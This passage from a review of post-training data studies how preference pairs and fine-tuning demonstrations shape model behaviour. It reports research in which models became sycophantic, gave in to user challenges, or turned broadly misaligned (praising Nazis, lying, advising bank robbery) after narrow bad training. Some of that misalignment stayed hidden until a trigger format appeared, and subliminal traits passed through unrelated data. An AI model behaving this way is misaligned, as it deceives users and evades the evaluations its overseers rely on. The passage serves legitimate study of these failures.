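$$\log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. Training on this reward moves the model toward $C$ and away from $R$ in every respect in which they differ, and some of those differences may show up only in conversations unlike the training prompts. Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time. The trained model's 38.1% is far above both, much as DPO on responses with three headings over two produced a model that used 81.

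To test the explanation, they trained 15 more models on responses from other pairs of generators. The logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' switching rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. But some individual results don't fit. Qwen3-14B switched slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), so choosing its responses over the smaller model's should have made Olmo 3 a little less sycophantic. Instead, Olmo 3's switching rate rose to 24.5%, and with the two generators reversed it fell to 6.6%. Some other difference between stronger and weaker models must contribute. One possibility is instruction-following, since several of the challenges tell the model to correct itself and a model that follows instructions better may be more likely to comply.

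Blank and colleagues then tried to filter out the training pairs responsible. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between chosen and rejected responses matched that change. Removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had little effect, although the same method had reduced a different fault by 63% in an earlier study. Under Olmo 3's training settings, the 25,000 pairs that a second scoring method rated most likely to induce sycophancy had the same effect as 25,000 random pairs.

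Filtering is hard here because many of the pairs that cause the behaviour remain afterwards. Training on 50,000 random pairs labelled by model size gave a rate of 27.3%, and training on 75,000 gave 31.1%. A filter that removes 60,000 pairs leaves at least 65,000 labelled this way, enough to produce most of the effect unless the removed pairs were unusually influential.

Blank and colleagues recommend using generators with similar levels of sycophancy, in practice by letting a judge choose among responses from many models. The results for Tülu 3 8B support this. Its official preference data, which a judge labelled, lowered the model's sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When they kept the prompts but had the two Qwen3 models write the responses, DPO instead raised the rate to 27.0%. But judged pairs still raised Olmo 3's rate, and the result for Qwen3-14B and 4B suggests that matching the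 generators' rates is not enough by itself.

### How much sycophancy is already there after SFT

Olmo 3's rate of giving in more than doubled only when the user challenged its answer without suggesting another. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, before any training on preference pairs, and 96.7% of the time after DPO.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. They ran three tests on Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B at each stage of training. After SFT, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On SycEval, in which the user disputes a correct answer with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, Olmo 3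 scored 60.5% after SFT, 63.8% after DPO and 67.9% at the end of training.

The two papers' results are more alike than their titles suggest. DPO raised Olmo 3's score on all three of Yang and colleagues' tests, and it lowered Tülu 3's score on both SycEval and Blank and colleagues' test. The results differ in the size of the change. A model that already gives in 97.5% of the time can't get much worse, but Olmo 3 had room to rise by almost 40 points on SycEval. SycEval's rebuttals include arguments and citations, so they may expose a different weakness from a bare "Are you sure?" A developer would do well to test both kinds of challenge.

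Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets for all three models, and many of the top ones involved personas. SFT also used far more examples than preference training, about 17 times as many for Olmo 3. But they didn't retrain the models without the high-scoring datasets. Blank and colleagues' filter failed, so a high score of this kind may not identify data worth removing.

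### Narrow bad demonstrations with broad effects

Bad demonstrations can affect a model's answers on subjects they don't cover. Betley and colleagues reported this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) after training GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

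Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in their tests. The second control matters more for curation because its responses were identical to those in the harmful dataset, so checking the responses alone could not have told the two apart.

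In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect. Subtle errors, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. In their similar experiment, Ouyang, T and Jin tested each model only on the subject it was trained on, so they would not have noticed this kind of change.

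To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues split the model's activations into simpler components, called features. One feature, which responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, was more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that becoming more like a malicious one is an easy way to fit training examples of bad advice, but also makes the model adopt that character's other habits. This would also explain the harmless control, since a well-meaning assistant might write insecure code for a class.

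### How much clean data helps

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The feature for questionable characters had already become more active when 5% of answers were incorrect, though the tests still showed no misalignment. They also trained the insecure-code model further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, it gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Further training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, with misaligned answers 0.5% of the time.

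Dubiński and colleagues show that adding clean data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, then asked them eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. But when the researchers used a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to request answers formatted as Python strings, those rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%, even with only 20% insecure code in the data.

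We can expect from the SFT loss that bad behaviour may be confined to one kind of prompt, but we can't predict from it how similar a prompt must be to trigger the behaviour. In one experiment, the test questions had nothing to do with programming, yet a request for a Python string was enough to bring out the bad behaviour. In another, 20% of the demonstrations were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

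The boundary may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of the training data was insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90%. Wang and colleagues' clean examples were also code, so nothing in the prompt separated the good examples from the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues' clean examples were chat, which resembles the test questions. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two papers also used different graders.

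Unwanted behaviour can stay hidden even when the training data contains no benign examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a Qwen 2.5 14B model trained on medical advice with no benign examples gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the prompt contained a trigger, and never without it.

Training on clean data after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. When Dubiński and colleagues followed the insecure code with 10,000 examples of ordinary chat, GPT-4o's rate of bad answers under the Python prompt dropped to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, and most of the remaining bad answers came from two of the eight questions.

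Researchers also tested inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the bad examples during training. The prompt is meant to account for the behaviour so that the model doesn't treat it as its normal character. Misalignment fell on the standard questions, but GPT-4.1 became misaligned again under innocent prompts, including one that told it to be truth-seeking. Whether the original study's control was harmless also depended on the model and the prompt. When the questions imitated the classroom requests in the training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%.

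Low rates of misalignment are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on two harmless datasets, one of them about scatological preferences. By the usual scoring method, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers were misaligned, compared with the 4.0% that an earlier paper reported for training on deliberately bad code. A rate of a few percent may therefore reflect general disruption from fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that any single rate also depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. The rates above 20% under the Python prompt are much stronger evidence, because GPT-4o without the extra training scored zero in the same test.

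### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A reviewer with the right skills could find insecure code in training data, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described and named in 2025, the data contains nothing for a reviewer to find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every response that contains anything but numbers and separators. The researchers train a student model on the remaining responses, without the system prompt, and the student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

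Cloud and colleagues found that the student usually picked up the trait only if it shared a base model with the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later work on why. The teacher's trait changes its choice of number at only a few positions, and hiding those positions from the student removes most of the effect. The system prompt acts on the teacher much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector as it fits the numbers. A student with different parameters could presumably fit the same numbers through a change unrelated to cats.

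Skills can transfer the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had been trained to count letters, and did so with 97.6% accuracy, answered 11,000 unrelated prompts from Alpaca. A student with the same base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gained 16.8 points at counting letters after training on those answers. A control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve. A student from the Nemotron family scored about the same as its own control (9.5% against 9.3%).

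Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the training method and the system prompt. They used LoRA, whose rank sets how many independent directions of change the added parameters allow, and transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. With a teacher that preferred wolves and Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time at the best rank, up from 8.9% before training. When they tested without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%.

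Later results cast doubt on both the dependence on LoRA and the need for a shared base. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA, and between models that differ in initial parameters, pretraining data, size or architecture. Those experiments used pretrained models instead of finished chat models, which may account for part of the difference. For chat models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found some transfer between different chat models, using a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher, a hundred times as many as Nief and colleagues used per dataset. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none before training, while a Qwen student did so in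 57 to 80%. A shared base therefore seems to help transfer a lot, but may not be required.

Experiments with number sequences may also understate the risk from ordinary text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that natural language can carry a trait between architectures, which number sequences mostly fail to do. Developers who train on model-written answers use natural language, often from an earlier version of the same model. Choosing responses to which the student model already assigns high probability, as GRAPE does, may favour the sources from which traits pass most easily, but none of these studies tested this.

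### Screening the data and testing the model

Screening works best when a minority of examples causes most of the harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour, can find the examples that drive emergent misalignment. It also cites successful filtering of production datasets with the activation-based method that later failed on Olmo 3's sycophancy. The results probably differ because a developer can delete individual bad answers about medicine, whereas a difference between two generators affects every pair they produced.

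Screening the generators makes more sense for that second kind of problem. Before paying for 100,000 responses, a developer can ask each candidate model the same behavioural questions and avoid pairing models that differ widely in an unwanted trait. The results for Qwen3-14B and 4B show that this check will miss some cases.

The developer has to test the trained model on behaviour outside the training tasks, and compare it with the model before training and with one trained on harmless data. Standard questions are not enough, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest asking them again in the format of each data source, for example as a request for code if the data include code. Measuring the model's internal features may give an earlier warning, as it did for Wang and colleagues when 5% of the data was bad, but only for a fault that someone has already learned to recognise.

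A small pilot run can also miss the problem. Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time before DPO, 14.3% after DPO on 10,000 of the pairs labelled by model size, and 33.0% after DPO on 100,000 of them.

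## Audits of the preference datasets in use

Nobody has a list of the wrong labels in the preference datasets that developers train on, so auditors get a second label for the same pairs from another person, an LLM judge or a reward model, and count how often the two labels match. A mismatch can mean that the original label is wrong, that the second label is wrong, or that the two labels reflect different preferences.

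### How often people agree

Most published agreement rates for human labels are between 60% and 80%, compared with 50% for random choices between two responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) covers summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) covers Anthropic's chat data. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, and in a comparison run they gave a single overall preference.

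| Source | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with one another | 72% |
| | Labellers with researchers, one subset | 77% |
| | Researchers with one another, same subset | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labellers with one another | 72.6% |
| | Unscreened labellers with one another | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |
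| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, overall preference | 61.7% |
| | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.0% |
| | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.5% |

Anthropic's researchers called their 63% agreement rate poor. They had picked workers for the quality of their writing rather than filtering them by agreement, expecting that people who held interesting conversations would also choose well between responses. At one stage about 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, so one person's habits could affect a noticeable share of it.

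An agreement rate is not an accuracy rate. If each labeller is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, two labellers agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

An agreement rate of 72% then implies that $a$ is 0.83, so about 17% of labels are wrong. But agreement would also be 72% if everyone agreed on 44% of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest. Majority votes can distinguish the two cases. With independent errors, the majority of three labellers should agree with a fourth person about 78% of the time. With random guessing on the disputed pairs, the figure would stay at 72%, because the majority of three random guesses is still random. In the summarization project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so most of the disagreements probably did not come from random guessing.

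Even this test can't distinguish labeling errors from differences in taste, because it would produce the same figures if 83% of people sincerely preferred one response and 17% preferred the other.

### Error and taste

Some disagreement is due to error. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. In the summarization project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of pairs they had discussed. A rise that large suggests that one of them had often missed something, although people sometimes give way without being persuaded.

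Other disagreements would remain however carefully annotators worked, because their preferences differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied Community Alignment, a dataset that records which annotator gave each label, and estimated how strongly various traits of a response affected each annotator's choices. The most divisive trait was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

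Two labellers may also agree that one response is more helpful and the other safer, but choose different winners because they weigh helpfulness and safety differently. That would explain why agreement in *Safe RLHF* was higher on each separate question than on the overall preference. Separate labels also let the developer, rather than each labeller, decide how much weight safety gets.

When a preference is a matter of taste, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the majority's size. If 82% of labels favour lists, the model that best fits them under DPO with a low $\beta$ will use lists almost every time, which doesn't help people who prefer paragraphs. Movva and colleagues instead learned each annotator's preference between lists and paragraphs from up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the annotator's other choices by only about 1%.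 They limited the method to formatting because tailoring political content to each user could create echo chambers.

Labelling the same pair repeatedly isn't always the best use of money either, even when all the disagreement is error. By the $(1-2e)^2$ rule for weak preferences, with a 17% error rate, three pairs with one label each are worth about 1.3 clean pairs, while one pair with three labels is worth about 0.7. The summarization project usually collected one label per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible. Its researchers also found that removing low-confidence labels made their reward model less accurate, and that removing workers with poor agreement didn't help.

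### LLM judges

*HREF* (2024) directly compares LLM judges with people. Four educated native English speakers compared the two responses in each of 1,752 examples. GPT-4 judges agreed with them 63 to 67% of the time on average, depending on the version and method, and 53 to 76% of the time in individual task categories. *When Data is the Algorithm* cites a similar range, 59 to 68%, for agreement between people and the labels in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. People agree with one another slightly more often in most of the projects above, but the comparison is rough because those projects used different responses.

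At the same agreement rate, a model judge's errors are likely to be more systematic than those of many different people, because the judge has the same biases on every pair. Lambert warns that GPT-4 and similar judges favour long responses and responses like their own. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them, so some of the high ratings may reflect a style similar to its own.

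Human labels wouldn't remove every such preference. On Chatbot Arena, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 points after they controlled for length. A preference for formatting is a bias only when the formatting doesn't help the reader, and readers of the dataset can't tell from either kind of label when that is the case.

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected responses the same score, and in those cases the choice of winner can be arbitrary. A developer can find these ties without having the responses rated again, because the dataset includes the scores.

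### Auditing five datasets with a reward model

*When Data is the Algorithm* audited five open datasets: TuluDPO (the Tülu 3 preference data), UltraFeedback, ORPO, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. Llama 3.3 70B labelled each prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, scored both responses. In every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, the rejected response scored at least as high as the chosen one in 20 to 30% of pairs.

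To see whether these pairs do harm, the researchers removed them and ran DPO on the rest. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both after SFT on the Tülu 3 demonstrations. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, mismatches removed | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, mismatches removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
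| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

All ten averages rose, so the gains are unlikely to be chance, even though they are small. There was no control run that removed the same number of pairs at random. On HelpSteer3, a newer set with human labels, removing mismatched pairs again raised the average, by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered the average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. That fits the earlier finding that widening the gap soon stops helping, though this filter probably also left less data than the first.

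The researchers then combined the five datasets into a new one, UltraMix. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt that was not very easy and a chosen response that scored higher than the rejected one and above the bottom quarter of its dataset. For code they kept only the top fifth. Removing duplicate prompts left 170,000 pairs. This set was weak on coding and following instructions, so they added 17,000 math and code pairs and then 3,000 pairs that ask for information or reasoning.

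| Training data | Pairs | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Reward-order filter only | | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Prompt-quality filter only | | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, more math and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final UltraMix set beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested, with 30% fewer pairs. But the recipe was revised based on scores from the same benchmarks used to report the results, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. About 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, so a comparison with a random TuluDPO sample of the same size as UltraMix would have been useful.

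The last 3,000 pairs are also probably less powerful than they look. According to the published shares of each source, the final step added nearly 12,000 pairs from TuluDPO and removed about 9,000 from UltraFeedback. Some of these may be the same prompts under a different source name, since TuluDPO includes much of UltraFeedback, but the gain still can't be confidently credited to 3,000 new examples.

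The reward-order filter helped on every dataset separately but did worse than TuluDPO when applied alone to the combined pool. The reason is unclear. Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding test, was also lower than with TuluDPO (59.1 against 67.2), so too much code is probably not the explanation. A developer can't assume that a filter that works on one dataset will also produce a good mixture.

### How far to trust the reward model

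A mismatch can come from an error in the label or in the reward model, so a mismatch rate of 25% doesn't show that 25% of the labels are wrong. The rate would be the same if every label were right and the reward model were right 75% of the time, or if each were right about 85% of the time and their errors were independent. Two people comparing the same responses also disagree about 25% of the time.

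FsfairX is also not fully independent of the data being audited. Its training data included UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's chat data. Its scores will tend to match the labels it was trained on, including any consistent bias in them, so the audit may miss errors in UltraFeedback and in the parts of TuluDPO taken from it. The researchers compared it with a second reward model on two datasets and found a similar spread of reward gaps, but two models can have similar spreads and still score the rejected response higher on different pairs.

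Some mismatches come from the way the auditors built the pairs. HelpSteer's annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the auditors labeled the response with the higher mean rating as chosen. A long, complicated response could therefore be labeled as chosen even though no annotator had preferred it overall.

A reward model can still be more accurate than a single labeller, because it learns from many labels and random errors partly cancel. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model picked the better response 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%. But in each of its three most confident mistakes, the model preferred a sophisticated but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. Anthropic had not expected its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, so the workers may well have rewarded such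 answers. Movva and colleagues later found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate in HH-RLHF by 14 points.

A reward model is therefore a reasonable check for scattered mistakes, but it can't reveal a preference that it shares with the labels. To find such a preference, an auditor has to know which qualities the labels reward.

### Describing what a dataset rewards

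*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) introduced a method for compressing a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which people can inspect for bias. Movva and colleagues' method converts both responses in a pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks its input into a few simpler parts, then represents each difference using about four of 32 features. An LLM reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses. Another LLM applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results match the feature.

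The last step estimates how each feature affects the label:

$$\Pr(\text{A is chosen}) = \sigma(c + b_j z_j + g\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ measures how much more response A has feature $j$ than response B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. The numbers $c$, $b_j$ and $g$ are fitted to the data. Including $\ell$ keeps the effect of length from being attributed to other features. Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance, so they leave a good part of what the labels reward undescribed. The analysis excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding.

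The strongest preference on Chatbot Arena was against refusing requests, which lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found correct refusals of toxic requests losing to responses that often contained unsafe content. HH-RLHF's annotators had the opposite preference, and complying with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets is therefore training on contradictory labels.

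Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a 3B reward model on the result. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model trained on the original labels had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Scores on other subjects didn't change significantly. The researchers didn't train an assistant with the new labels, so their effect on an assistant is unknown.

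The voters probably did prefer the responses they chose, so these labels weren't errors in the usual sense. Swapping the labels replaces the voters' preference with the developer's. That is easy to defend for toxic requests, but it would be harder to defend further down the list if some of those voters were objecting to needless refusals. A developer should therefore read the pairs before deciding where to stop swapping.

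Reading the pairs can also change what a feature seems to mean. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. They probably preferred other responses because the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid sustainability when a user asks about it.

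Arena votes affect evaluation as well as training, because researchers use Arena rankings to check other benchmarks, including length-controlled AlpacaEval. When Movva and colleagues recomputed the rankings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on Arena's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which would raise its chance of beating an evenly matched opponent from 50% to about 66%.

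The first part of the method needs no labels, so a developer can run it before paying for any. The annotators for Community Alignment and PRISM, another dataset, had the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone, style and whether they answered at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differed more in substance. If the responses in a pair don't differ on a value the developer cares about, collecting more labels for them won't show which side people prefer.

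## What developers report about their own data

Developers know what they collected, what they discarded and what they tried first, while an auditor has to infer this from the finished dataset. Some developers publish this information, but their reports seldom show what each choice contributed unless the team changed one step and measured the result.

### Llama 2's 27,540 demonstrations

Meta argued for small demonstration sets in *Llama 2* (2023), under the heading "Quality Is All You Need". The developers began SFT with public instruction data and found that many third-party sets lacked quality and variety, especially for dialogue. Results improved notably when they set aside millions of those examples and used a much smaller number commissioned from annotators. They concluded that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough and stopped at 27,540.

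The switch changed both the source and the amount of data, so it is better evidence for using the new source than for using a small set. The source clearly mattered, since data from different annotation vendors led to markedly different models.

Meta had a second reason to stop collecting demonstrations. Its developers compared 180 human-written answers with answers from their own SFT model and were surprised that the model's were often as good. SFT trains a model to copy the mixture of answers in its data, so once the model matches its annotators, more of their demonstrations can add little except on subjects the earlier ones missed. Meta moved the annotators to comparing responses instead and collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. The reward models trained on these comparisons were still improving when the report came out, so "Quality is all you need" described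 only the demonstrations.

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the current model, and rated how much better their choice was. Meta collected new comparisons every week because a reward model trained on responses from an old version of the model can quickly become less accurate on responses from a new one. The reward model for helpfulness agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they rated "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those they rated "negligibly better" or were unsure about.

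Meta kept the close pairs and put the ratings into the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger for pairs that annotators rated further apart. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 when $m$ is 0 and 0.69 when $m$ is 1, so training pushes the scores further apart when the margin is larger. The DPO loss has no margin term. According to *Llama 2*, the margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with clearly different responses.

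Meta left out every safety comparison in which its annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

### Tülu 3's preference prompts

The Allen Institute for AI built about 270,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, with responses from many models and ratings from GPT-4o. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that adding new prompts improved the model after DPO, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. A set of 383,000 pairs on 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts worked about as well, on average, as a set with one pair per prompt. New prompts can add kinds of requests that more pairs for the same prompts cannot.

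The developers also found that prompts absent from the SFT data worked better than prompts reused from it. For Olmo 3, a later model, the institute nevertheless took most of the preference prompts from the SFT pool.

### Olmo 3's demonstrations

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of post-training data, and the Allen Institute for AI released the data along with the models. Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The 7B Think model trained on 2,268,468 demonstrations and the Instruct model on 2,152,112. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for Instruct began from the Think model after its own SFT, so Instruct had trained on over four million demonstrations in all. In a test on a development version, starting from the Think model raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8.

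The Think set has fewer distinct prompts than examples. Its largest source has 752,997 math examples, which come from about 47,000 problems with 16 solutions each. Much of the code data also has several solutions per problem.

Most of the prompts came from earlier open collections, including OpenThoughts, Tülu 3 and WildChat. QwQ-32B wrote most of the reasoning for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote it for chat and safety. A 16,000-token limit had cut off some of the OpenThoughts solutions. The team generated these again with a 32,000-token limit and discarded any that were still incomplete, since training on them would teach a model to leave its own solutions incomplete.

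They then filtered the responses. Programs ran the code against test cases and checked that answers obeyed instructions such as a word limit. Other filters removed unclear licences, endless repetition, text with many Chinese characters, and statements in which a response claimed to come from another company's model. Most filters removed less than 1% of a source, but two sources lost about half of their examples:

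- In a new sample of 74,997 WildChat conversations, 48% failed a filter that removed prompts and responses tagged as unsafe in the collection's own metadata.
- Of 286,003 examples with checkable instructions, 135,851 remained. The repetition, language and content filters account for less than 2% of the loss, so the check for correct answers probably removed most of the rest.

Another fault in chat logs was repetition, which a reader of single examples would miss. In an intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts for reinforcement learning, a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and three others appeared about 1,000 times each. Each role-play request might be harmless, but together they would have taken up a good part of the training, so the team limited each character to ten appearances.

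To decide how much of each kind of data to use, the developers trained a model on a base mix of 100,000 examples, then trained other models, each on the same mix plus up to 100,000 examples of one kind. These are some of the results for Instruct, measured on an OLMo 2 model. HumanEval+ is a coding test.

| Added to the base mix | MATH | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
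| Mathematics | 14.2 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
| Code | 6.9 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
| Precise instructions | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| WildChat conversations | 6.9 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |

Each kind of data raised scores most on the test for its own subject, and often lowered scores on other tests. The added examples also made the training sets larger, but size alone wouldn't produce gains that match the subject so closely. In similar experiments for Think, nearly every source helped on at least one test, so the final mix includes part of every source the developers tried.

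### Imitation and contrast on the same responses

Descriptions of Olmo 3 give different numbers of preference pairs because its models used different sets. The 7B Think model used 150,000 pairs, the 32B Think model 200,000 and the 7B Instruct model 259,922.

For Think, the team used Geng and colleagues' recipe, with Qwen3 32B as the strong model and Qwen3 0.6B as the weak one. They filtered only the chosen responses because they thought faults in the rejected ones might provide useful contrast. They then compared DPO on the pairs with further SFT on the chosen responses alone.

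| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where Qwen3 32B beat the SFT model on every test. Student models often learn poorly from a stronger teacher, which may partly explain the drop. Another possibility is that any further SFT on a smaller and different set of prompts would have disrupted what the model had learned. Continuing SFT on a sample of the original demonstrations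 would test this.

The experiment is good evidence that a response that is useless for imitation can still be useful in a preference pair. It can't show whether the chosen response matters more than the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, because the chosen responses came from a much stronger model and the gap was very wide. The trained model also didn't improve at everything the stronger generator does better. Qwen3 32B scored 25 points higher than Qwen3 0.6B on IFEval, but DPO on their responses lowered Olmo 3's score by 4.5 points.

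### Judged pairs and the loss of contrast

Instruct also used pairs labelled by a judge. The team first tried to improve the method from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge and using newer models to write the responses. The table shows how these and later changes affected a development version of the model.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests | AlpacaEval 2 | BIG-Bench Hard |
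|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 |
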